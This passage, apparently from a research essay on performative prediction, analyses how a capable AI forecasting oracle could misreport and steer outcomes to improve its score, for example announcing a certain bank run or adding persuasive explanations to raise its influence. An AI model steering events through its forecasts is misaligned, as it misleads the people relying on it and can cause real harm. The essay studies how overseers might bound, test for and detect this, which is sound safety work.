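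Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested experimentally whether changing the training method can have this effect. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own outputs. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would exploit it given enough capacity and training.

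"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses two small environments as "unit tests". The first is a prediction task with two random targets, both with an average of zero. The best current prediction is zero for each, but a prediction above 0.5 for one target removes the randomness of the other in the next round. A learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make the problem easier later. The second is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. The learning rule counts only the present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect, although constant cooperation would earn more in the long run.

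With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests and almost never exploited the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. The scoring method had not changed, and each learner's own updates still did not account for the future. But a learner that happened to make its environment easier scored better at the next comparison, so the selection step copied it.

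Failures also occurred when the selection step used only one round, which is harder to explain by a longer time horizon. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection relied on a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so gets a higher reward now. Two control experiments support this account. When they replaced the selection step with a policy gradient, cooperation appeared only if the gradient summed rewards over more than one round. Q-learning, which used no population and gave no weight to future reward, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, apparently because of the same correlation.

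The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier then benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over its rivals. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. With only ten learners and selection after every step, however, cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

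The remedy did not work well in their larger simulation, a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by narrowing its audience. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy sooner and changed users faster than ordinary training did. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more above 60% accuracy and less below it. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could respond to the incentive.

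These are toy environments, and Krueger and colleagues made the unit tests simple enough that a learner would probably find any incentive its training revealed. In real forecasting, the reward for steering might be too small and noisy to learn from. The learners in their tests influence later rounds, whereas the oracle in the linear example changes the answer to the question it is currently forecasting. Still, the experiments show that an outer layer of selection can undo the protection provided by the inner training method. Keeping whichever version has the best live record adds such a layer.

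### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters, with a proper score on the outcome as the reward. Most of this work gives the model nothing to influence, although the training resembles the policy-gradient case and so seems a likely way to produce a capable oracle.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as its reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses resolved questions, to train a forecasting agent that can use tools. It proves that any policy that maximises the full training objective, which also rewards correct formatting, is an optimal forecaster. But the proof assumes the correct answer is a probability determined by a dated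 collection of documents. The agent's forecast has no effect on that probability, so the result does not extend to published forecasts that people act on.

Resolved questions are convenient because the reward is available immediately. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that rewards in live forecasting are sparse and delayed. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the delay in *FutureWorld*. Every evening their system collects about 500 yes/no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will be within a certain range. An agent searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. The next evening the system retrieves the outcomes, scores the forecasts with the negative Brier score, and updates the model. It discarded questions whose outcomes were not yet available, about 36% on average. Three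 open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

This is a feedback loop between a forecast and later events, so it could in principle reward the system for steering those events. That is unlikely, because the system stores its forecasts instead of publishing them, so hardly anyone could react to them. It is also unlikely because the update rule, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the four forecasts for a question with each other, using a single shared outcome.

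The shared outcome would matter even if the forecasts were public. If one of the four made the event more predictable, all four scores would tend to improve together, and GRPO would remove the common gain by subtracting the group's average score. In the linear example, if the four forecasts scatter symmetrically around an average of m and the size of the update depends only on the difference from the group's mean score, the expected push on m is proportional to f(m) − m. This is the same direction as in stop-gradient training, and it leads to the fixed point. A real language model is more complicated than one adjustable number, but the example shows that knowing a model was trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes isn't enough to determine whether its training rewards steering. Steering earns credit when forecasts produce different outcomes and are compared by how well each predicted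 its own, as in population-based training.

Extreme forecasts alone also do not show that a predictor is steering outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the forecasts of models trained on outcomes can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training, and treats this as a likely sign that the model is not searching and reasoning properly.

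One possible cause of the overconfidence is that standard GRPO divides the difference between each score and the group average by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose an event has a 60% chance regardless of the forecast, and the forecasts cluster around 0.6. If the event happens, the higher forecasts score better, and if it doesn't, the lower ones score better by a larger margin, in a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2. Without the division, these effects balance, since 0.6 × 0.8 equals 0.4 × 1.2. The division gives both cases equal weight, so training pushes the forecasts up six times out of ten and down by the same amount the other four, which makes the model overconfident even though its forecasts don't affect the event.

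### What training on past events leaves open

A developer who trains a model only on resolved questions never rewards steering, but the model may still steer. Hudson and Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) that such training leaves the model's behaviour on self-fulfilling questions undetermined. The historical data contain no case in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, so policies that differ only in such cases all have the same training loss.

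If a model first encounters the linear example after deployment, with α = 0.4, its forecast depends on which policy it learned. If it learned to report the probability it expects once its answer is public, it would report 0.60. If it learned to report whatever earns the best expected score, it would report 0.80. If it learned to forecast a world in which nobody reads its answer, it would report a probability that f does not specify. All three policies produce the same forecasts on past events, so historical accuracy cannot distinguish them.

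Hudson and Treutlein would like an oracle to be "consequence-blind", meaning that it disregards the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They think this is unlikely to arise by default. Myopia, which they define as treating every prediction as a separate episode, is a weaker property. A myopic oracle has no reason to give a bad answer today to get easier questions tomorrow, but it may still choose today's answer because it will help bring about the predicted event. Myopia therefore doesn't determine what the oracle reports in the linear example, where everything happens within one question.

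Even when a model can estimate how its predictions will affect the outcome, someone still has to choose which prediction to announce. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports simulations in which a model receives the announced prediction as an extra input and estimates the outcome that would follow. This can make the model much more accurate, but the model then has a separate estimate for each possible announcement. In the simulations, the choice of announcement had a very large effect on the outputs.

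One reply is that careful credit assignment solves the problem. If a developer trains only on predictions that nobody saw before the outcome was known, no prediction can earn a reward by causing its own success. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle applies this idea by earning a reward only when a random event has kept its answer hidden. Bengio and colleagues impose a related requirement on their whole training process.

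This seems to solve the incentive problem, provided that the separation is real. Hudson and Treutlein point out that it may be imperfect. Operators who want an answer will probably ask the same question several times in slightly different words. If they read one version and hide another, the hidden answer is scored against an outcome that the visible answer has already affected. Training then puts some pressure on the model to find fixed points, which are answers that are correct when announced.

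The reply does less to answer the underspecification argument, because training on either hidden answers or past events doesn't teach the model what to do when its answer affects the outcome. A very capable model could work out from general knowledge that some forecasts fulfil themselves, even if it never saw one in training. How it would use that knowledge depends on which of the equally successful policies it had learned.

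Hudson and Treutlein suggest that if training favours simpler policies, it should favour honest reporting. The honest policy and the score-maximising policy both have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximising policy also needs an extra calculation that never raises its score in training. Treutlein and Hudson similarly suggest that a model trained on historical data may learn an accurate picture of the world without learning to optimise outcomes through its predictions.

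This argument is fairly persuasive for a system that has only learned to forecast. It is weaker for a forecaster built on a general-purpose language model, because developers may already have trained that model to choose actions for their effects. The model would then be able to work out which answer leads to the best result before its forecasting training began, and using that ability might not add much complexity. It is unclear from theory alone which consideration is stronger.

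### Whether language models exploit their influence

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes an experiment that could help decide this. The experimenter tells a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks it about something complex, such as which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. If the model favours predictable outcomes, its predictions should be biased towards simple experiments. No published study appears to have run this test on a language model, or otherwise measured whether a trained forecaster shifts its reports when they can affect the result.

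The closest study, *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026), is about awareness of influence. Park gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro increasing amounts of information about George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that prices and forecasts help shape the markets they describe. The models then made forecasts for the dot-com bubble and the global financial crisis. Those events were already over, so the forecasts could not change them. The study can therefore show how models forecast when they know that markets react to expectations, but not whether they would use their own influence to improve their scores.

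Field data would be hard to interpret, because publishing predictions can influence people in ways that make a predictor more accurate, even if it isn't trying to steer them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. The AI followed a fixed policy, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to its predictions, mainly when it kept predicting that they would take both boxes.

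A controlled test could avoid that problem by reusing the linear example. The experimenter would describe an event that has a 60% chance if the forecast stays sealed, and explain that a published forecast would change the chance according to f with α = 0.4. An honest model should report 0.60 in both conditions. A capable oracle would report 0.60 when sealed and 0.80 when published, while a model that training had made overconfident would exaggerate in both. As a further check, the experimenter could move the fixed point to 0.4, which should lower the oracle's published forecast to 0.20. The test would measure only how a model answers a described scenario, and a model that had learned to steer in deployment might not steer in the test.

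## The assumption that predictions have little influence

The retraining theorem assumes that the world responds weakly to the predictor. A weak response could also limit a capable oracle, because an oracle that accounts for its influence gains little from steering outcomes when that influence is small. How much protection this gives depends on which of at least three quantities "influence" refers to.

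### Rates and totals

The sensitivity ε is the highest rate at which the data respond to predictions anywhere in the range. The slope f′(p) is the rate at which the event's probability changes when the oracle slightly raises a report of p. In the linear example the slope is α everywhere, so ε equals |α|.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a total instead of a rate. They consider a firm that could take any action a from some set, such as deploying one of several predictors. Let z(u) be participant u's data as things stand, and z_a(u) the data that would result from action a. The firm's performative power is

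P = max over a of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

In words, it is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with a single action. An investigator chooses the people, the data and the distance used to measure the change. For a video platform, the distance could be the change in the minutes each viewer spends on radical content.

An event's probability can be very sensitive to small changes in the report even when no report can change it much. Suppose an event has a 58% chance after any report below 0.49 and a 62% chance after any report above 0.51, with a steady rise in between. The slope of that rise is 2, so ρ is 2 and the retraining theorem does not apply. Yet no report can move the event's probability by more than four percentage points, and retraining reaches 0.62 within two refits from any starting point. In the linear example with α = 0.9, the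 theorem does apply, but the oracle can bring about any probability from 0.06 to 0.96. An overseer who knows that retraining will converge therefore still knows very little about how far the predictor could move events.

A firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering. Suppose the firm ignores its influence and fits a model to data from any past deployment. Proposition 1 of *Performative Power* states that this model's performative risk, its loss on the data that result from deploying it, exceeds the lowest possible by at most 4LP, where L is the largest change in the loss per unit change in a data point. On the past data, the fitted model does at least as well as the model with the lowest performative risk. The data under each of the firm's models lie within P of the present data, so the data under any two models lie within 2P of each other. Each model's loss therefore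 changes by at most 2LP between the past data and the data that result from deploying it, which gives a gap of at most 4LP between the two models. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with low performative power to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

This limit can be far above the actual gain. In the linear example with α = 0.1 and a current report of 0.6, the most disruptive report is 0, which lowers the event's probability by 0.06. If the lower report never turns a "no" into a "yes", P is also 0.06, and with L = 1 the limit on the gain is 0.24. The oracle's actual gain over the fixed point is 0.01α²/(1 − 2α) for α up to 4/9, or 0.000125 here. Because the gain grows roughly with the square of α, the oracle gains very little from steering when its influence is weak.

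A tiny gain is hard to discover by trial and error. At α = 0.1, it would take more than five million forecasts each of the honest report and the best-scoring report before the expected difference in their average scores reached two standard errors. At α = 0.4, it would take about 5,500 of each. This is some reassurance about a system that has to learn steering from its rewards, but less about an oracle that already knows f, because it can calculate the best-scoring report however small the gain is.

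### How far the oracle will misreport

Even a perfect optimiser cannot misreport by much if the event barely responds. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues makes this precise. For a yes/no question scored by squared error, it states that the oracle's best report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |p − ½|.

The reason is a trade-off in the oracle's expected score. Raising p slightly changes that score in two ways. With the event's probability held fixed, the score changes by −2(p − f(p)) per unit of p, which lowers it when the report is already too high. But raising p also changes the event's probability by f′(p) per unit, and each unit of probability changes the score by 2p − 1. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, these effects cancel, so p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½). With α = 0.4 and a report of 0.80, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the 12-point exaggeration found earlier.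 When the best report is 0 or 1, the oracle cannot exaggerate further, and the misreport can be smaller than the formula gives.

For other scores and for questions with more outcomes, the limit is the slope of f times the size of the oracle's stake, divided by the curvature of the score. A rule that penalises errors steeply relative to the stake therefore allows less misreporting.

Theorem 4 limits how far the report p can be from the fixed point. If the slope of f never exceeds some L_f below 1, there is exactly one fixed point p*. The distance from p to p* is at most the misreport plus the gap between f(p) and p*, and that gap is at most L_f times the distance. Solving for the distance gives a limit of L_f/(2(1 − L_f)) for a yes/no question under squared error. The table compares both limits with the oracle's behavior in the linear example.

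| Largest slope | Limit on misreport | Misreport in the linear example | Limit on distance from fixed point | Distance in the linear example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The limits hold for every response with the given slope, so an overseer needs only a reliable cap on influence and not the whole of f. With a cap of 0.1, the overseer can trust a capable oracle's report to within five percentage points. The worst case does occur: if the fixed point is about 94.4%, the oracle announces 100% and the event happens 95% of the time. (For yes/no questions, a developer who knows the cap can also design a scoring rule with an even tighter limit.)

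Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, and an institution can shrink that bound by adding a penalty to the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that doing the same for an oracle would defeat the purpose, because a penalty makes the scoring rule improper, so the oracle would misreport even on questions where it had no influence.

They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. Each simulated response was a random linear function from the five reported probabilities to the five true ones. The results cover 948 of 1,000 such functions, because the other 52 took too long to solve. The best-scoring report had a mean inaccuracy of 0.100 and a mean distance from the fixed point of 0.152, both measured as straight-line distance across the five probabilities. An inaccuracy of 0.100 could mean that the oracle overstates one outcome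 by about nine percentage points and understates each of the other four by about two. A quarter of the reports had an inaccuracy above 0.138.

The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their simulations implies that the oracles had an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that a change in the report can shift the truth by an equal amount. That is substantial influence, and nothing suggests that real questions resemble the random linear functions in the simulations. The weak correlation between influence and inaccuracy, only 0.31, is more useful. The location of the fixed point mattered more than influence did. An oracle has a larger stake in the outcome when the probabilities are uneven, so two questions with equal influence can produce very different errors.

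### The bank run

The slope is constant in the linear example, but in the bank-run example, where f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), influence depends on the forecast. At the three fixed points, the slope is 0.40 (p = 0.1), 1.225 (p = 0.6) and 0.64 (p = 0.9). It exceeds 1 for forecasts between 0.30 and about 0.77 and peaks at 1.245. This makes ρ equal to 1.245, so the retraining theorem does not cover the example as a whole.

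With repeated retraining, the forecast chance of a run still settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. A forecast that starts at 0.50 falls to 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410 in the first three rounds of retraining, and reaches 0.107 after 11. Starting at 0.61 instead of 0.59 raises the eventual chance of a run by 80 percentage points.

The capable oracle's expected squared error after a forecast of p is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which has two low points.

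| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 (stable) | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 (fixed point, but retraining moves away) | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 (stable) | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Theorem 4 sets no limit on the oracle's forecast that a run is certain, because the slope exceeds 1 in places. Theorem 3 still applies, and with the local slope of 0.265 at p = 1 it limits the misreport to about 13 percentage points. The actual misreport is 5.4 points, so the forecast is fairly accurate. More seriously, the oracle has raised the chance of a run from 10% to almost 95%, which a limit on inaccuracy does not prevent.

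The oracle's choice also depends on how strongly depositors react to its forecast. After a forecast of 100%, the expected error is the chance that no run occurs. If depositors reacted slightly less, so that a run followed 92% of the time instead of 94.6%, the expected error would be 0.08 and the oracle would switch to forecasting 3%. The harm of a bank run would play no part in the switch, because the score does not count it.

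### Strong influence and the search for stable reports

When ρ exceeds 1, retraining can fail to converge even though a stable model exists. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is just above 1, so no efficient method is likely to work in general.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be very hard to find. The standard example uses a huge network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist because the path has to end somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest problems in this class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of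 strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is also PPAD-complete.

One construction shows why stable models can be hard to find. It starts with a function T whose fixed points are hard to compute. The data are a weighted average of the deployed model x and T(x), with nearly all the weight on x, and each refit copies the data. A model is then stable exactly when T(x) = x, so anyone who could find stable models could also compute the fixed points of T. The large weight on x keeps ρ close to 1.

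The hardness remains with squared error and a linear response. How far above 1 it begins depends on the precision required. With an error tolerance of 0.001, it already holds for problems with ρ no greater than about 1.07. An efficient method exists when ρ is sufficiently closer to 1 than that. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any unproved conjecture, that a method which learns about the response only by deploying models and refitting can need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

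These are worst-case results for models with many parameters, and they do not stop an oracle from answering one yes/no question. If f is continuous, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Checking the midpoint shows which half of the range must contain a fixed point, and repeating this 20 times locates one to within a millionth, however steep f is. In the bank-run example the first midpoint is 0.5, where f(p) is 0.476, so the search moves to the lower half and ends at 0.1. Even with two parameters, the hardness proof applies only if the required error is exponentially small.

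A capable oracle maximizes its expected score rather than looking for a fixed point. For a single question, it can calculate that score at each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and choose the best, so computational difficulty does not prevent it from steering the outcome. But for a joint forecast of hundreds of events that affect each other, even an honest oracle with full knowledge of f might be unable to find a forecast that is correct when announced, and it may be unable to find the best-scoring forecast either. In strategic classification, Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is hard in the worst case even to find a classifier that cannot be improved by changing a single verdict. A real oracle might therefore output whatever good forecast its search happens to reach, and its errors would be harder to predict than the ideal case suggests.

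### Several forecasters

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that in 1928 Oskar Morgenstern distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. *Performative Power* considers two lenders that compete for the same applicants with interchangeable loans and use only cut-offs at which they do not lose money. At a symmetric equilibrium, both lenders have zero performative power, because a lender that raised its cut-off would lose its applicants to the other, and one that lowered it would lose money.

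Forecasting doesn't fit this model very well. Applicants leave a lender that makes their lives harder, but readers have no similar reason to leave a forecaster whose exaggerations come partly true. Competition between forecasters is more likely to divide influence than to remove it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner also model divided influence, using a market in which each person picks one of many firms at random. As the number of firms grows, each has less power, and a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the whole market. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly and choose the performative optimum.

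The linear example shows how quickly this happens. Let α = 0.6, and suppose the event responds to the average of several oracles' reports. Each oracle chooses its best report, taking the others' as given.

| Number of oracles | Each oracle's report | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

With ten oracles, the exaggeration is less than one percentage point, although the reports together have as much influence as before. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the equilibrium prediction of a prediction market is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market.

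But if one system chooses all ten reports together, it will again announce 1.00. The result therefore depends on how many independent optimisers there are. Ten services that run the same model might count as ten optimisers if each instance takes the others' answers as given, or as one if their developer trains the model on their combined score.

### Measured influence

Experiments on AI advice give some idea of how large the response could be, although they measure people's judgements and choices rather than the probability of a forecast event. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) provides the most direct figures. Its 69 participants each played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a forecast, saw numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When the only advice was labelled "personal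 AI", participants gave it an estimated weight of 0.55 in their final forecast, so raising the advice by 10 units raised the forecast by 5.5. The weight was 0.65 for advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system and 0.55 for advice labelled as coming from a human expert.

These weights fell to 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.37 for the city's system when players saw advice from both, and players kept a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast. Many players also didn't consult the personal AI when doing so took a small effort. They viewed its advice in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code to see it, and in 25% when the code had ten characters. Multiplying 0.28 by 51% suggests that a one-unit change in the advice would move the average forecast by only about 0.14 units. This rough estimate combines results from different rounds of a small experiment with a fixed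 task order, and the researchers wrote the advice beforehand instead of using a live AI system.

The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and used the advice less than they could have. By contrast, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. These are self-reports, and some people would presumably have done the same without the advice.

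Studies with a comparison group find smaller effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first talked to a ChatGPT model gave the charity £25.80 on average, those who talked to another person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, even though participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The evidence for no effect was only weak to moderate.

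*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, talking to the AI brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This effect might not show up in an average over everyone, because the two groups move in opposite directions.

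Effects can be much larger when a system controls what people see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results and recorded clicks. Consistently moving the top result down could distort up to 66% of its traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this figure to estimate a search engine's power over a whole website. If 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while it is one of the top two results, and the average distortion in those positions is about 53%, Google can influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. The estimate depends as much on the site's reliance on Google as on the effect of each change in ranking.

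AI systems are gaining some of this reach. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), ChatGPT now handles a fifth as many searches as Google. That count, which OpenAI published in November 2026, excludes requests answered without searching the web. Users can read the answer without opening its sources, so they may see the material only through the system.

### Whether influence stays small

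The theorems require an upper limit on influence, but influence can vary below that limit because ε is the largest rate over all possible models. However, an experiment that tests one action shows only that performative power is at least as large as that action's effect, since a more effective action may exist.

A capable oracle has a reason to increase its influence on the outcome. Suppose it can either announce a bare number, for which α is 0.1, or add a persuasive explanation that raises α to 0.4. If it makes the best report in each case, its expected error is about 0.2399 with the bare number and 0.232 with the explanation, so it will explain. The advice experiments do not test this possibility, because the ChatGPT model that Maier and colleagues used had no instruction to produce any particular donation. When they asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to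 charity in 20 out of 20 tries, but in conversation it suggested an average of about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers. Results from an adviser that accommodates its users are little evidence of how far an adviser could move them if it chose its words for their effect.

A predictor also has more influence when it can answer each person separately. In the strategic classification model of *Performative Power*, a firm that can set a different rule for every individual has as much performative power as people's willingness to change their features allows. A chatbot can tailor its answer to each person, unlike a single published forecast, which has to affect everyone in the same way.

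Trust could raise influence further. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people weight advice by how precise they think it is. Someone with no other adviser gives a weight of 0.5 to advice that seems as precise as their own judgement, and 0.9 to advice that seems nine times as precise. If people judge precision by past accuracy, a better oracle will have more influence, and a measurement from its first months of use will underestimate its later influence.

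An oracle's influence does have limits. People give some weight to their own judgement, consult rival sources, and often don't ask the oracle at all. *Performative Power* also proves that a firm's power cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what its service is worth to people beyond their next-best option, so good alternatives limit even a monopolist's power. These limits are more reliable than a record of small effects, because they don't depend on which answers the oracle has tried so far.

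The size of a forecast's audience is probably the easiest limit on its influence to establish. If 5% of a city's drivers see a traffic forecast and the others do not react to what those drivers do, the forecast can change the route of at most 5% of drivers. The limit depends on that second condition, which fails in a bank run. A depositor who has never seen the forecast may still join the queue after noticing other people in it, so a forecast with a small audience can have a very large effect.

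## The assumption that the response is known and smooth

Anyone who wants to limit a predictor's influence has to know something about how people will respond to its predictions. The lender in strategic classification can work out the response from the cost function, and the learner in performative prediction can at least observe what happens after it deploys each model. But the overseer of a capable oracle knows less about the response than the oracle does.

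The assumption that the response is known is separate from the assumption that it is smooth. An overseer could know f exactly even if it jumps, or could know only that it never jumps. A more capable predictor widens the gap in knowledge but doesn't by itself make f jump. Jumps come mostly from the rules people follow when they act on a forecast.

### What the lender's knowledge is worth

The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues shows how much a lender gains from knowing the cost function. A separable cost has the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), where x is the applicant's present features and y is the new ones. Acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant can profitably move to y if c₂(y) is less than c₁(x) + 2. Everyone who moves can choose the accepted features with the lowest c₂, which we can call m, so the lender ends up accepting everyone whose c₁(x) is above m − 2. Any classifier therefore acts as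 a single cut-off on c₁. The lender only has to find the best cut-off, which is easy even when the rule separating good borrowers from bad is too complicated to learn efficiently.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) shows that this simplification depends on the form of the costs. It uses a strategic version of the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of applicants that the available classifiers can sort in every possible way once the applicants have responded. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the lender needs. For separable costs, the dimension is at most 2. If each applicant's costs can follow a different formula, the dimension is infinite even for straight-line classifiers on two features, and the theorem no longer guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough.

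Rough knowledge of the cost function may be good enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam-review data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they assumed to be only roughly correct. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

The overseer of a capable oracle can't use this algorithm because it requires knowing the cost function. The lender also uses its knowledge of people's responses to reach correct verdicts on their original features, whereas an oracle uses the same knowledge to improve its score.

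### Learning the response from what people do

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that doesn't know the costs. In each round, the learner publishes a linear spam filter and a message arrives. Spammers alter their messages to get past the filter, and honest senders do not. The learner sees the message as sent and then finds out whether it was spam, but it never sees the spammer's original message or costs, which can differ between spammers.

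Dong and colleagues judge the learner by its Stackelberg regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss the best single filter would have had, given how the same spammers would have responded to that filter. They prove that the learner's loss is convex if a spammer's cost depends only on the size and direction of the change and grows faster than in proportion to it, as squared distance does. The learner can then publish slightly different filters, compare the losses, and adjust its filter in the direction that lowers the loss. The only assumption it needs about costs is their general shape.

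Low Stackelberg regret should give an overseer little reassurance, because this measure rewards steering. In the linear example with α = 0.4, a forecaster's average Stackelberg regret can approach zero only if the forecaster reports close to 0.80 almost all the time. A learner whose average regret is guaranteed to approach zero therefore ends up behaving like a capable oracle, even if it knew nothing about f at the start.

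*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) gives a method that is more useful to an overseer. The learner deploys randomly chosen models and records the data that follow each one. It fits a simple formula for the response to these data, then calculates which model would do best if the formula were right. Let M be the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk according to the best-fitting formula. Let S be the largest further gap caused by limited data. The chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2(M + S), because the fitted formula can understate the chosen model's risk and overstate the best model's risk, each by up to M + S.

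When a method assumes a formula for the response, more data reduce the error from estimating that formula but not the error from the formula being wrong. Halving the estimation error takes only about four times as much data. A method that assumes no formula avoids the second error, but for a model with five parameters, the best-known such method needs about 64 times as much data to halve its error.

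A learner can predict well even with the wrong formula for the response. Lin and Zrnic consider a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² after a prediction of θ, and a learner who fits the straight line 0.5 + βθ. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the best-fitting line has β = 0.325, and the learner predicts 0.964, while the best prediction is 1. The learner's expected squared error is about 0.117 instead of 0.100, a much smaller loss than the 0.15 that the theorem allows.

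*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a limit on how far the chosen model itself can be from the best one. The limit requires the performative risk to be strongly convex under either the true response or the fitted formula. In the linear example, the true risk is strongly convex only when α is below ½.

An overseer could run the same experiment to find its own forecast. If the overseer's estimate of f is continuous and within three percentage points of the truth at every report, the estimate has a fixed point, and announcing that number gives a forecast that is wrong by at most three points. The overseer can publish the number or use it to check the oracle's report.

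To learn the response, someone other than the oracle has to vary the reports. If the oracle chooses them all, its record at α = 0.4 shows the same 12-point exaggeration every time, and an overconfident forecaster with no influence could produce the same record. To tell the two apart, the overseer has to publish some forecasts that aren't anyone's actual estimate. That may be acceptable for traffic, but in the bank-run example a random forecast of 70% could start a run.

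### When the model of people is wrong

An overseer could avoid such experiments by working out the response from a theory of how people behave. Strategic classification usually assumes that people know the classifier exactly and respond perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that such people either stop exactly at the cut-off or don't move. Their scores should therefore pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it.

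Real data mostly lack the pile-up at cut-offs that the theory predicts. A 2003 data set of American credit scores showed none at 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because lenders use different cut-offs and consider other information. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but teachers caused these jumps by adjusting marks, and they disappeared after grading was reformed. Together, the three cases suggest that people rarely know a rule, and control their own scores, as precisely as the theory requires.

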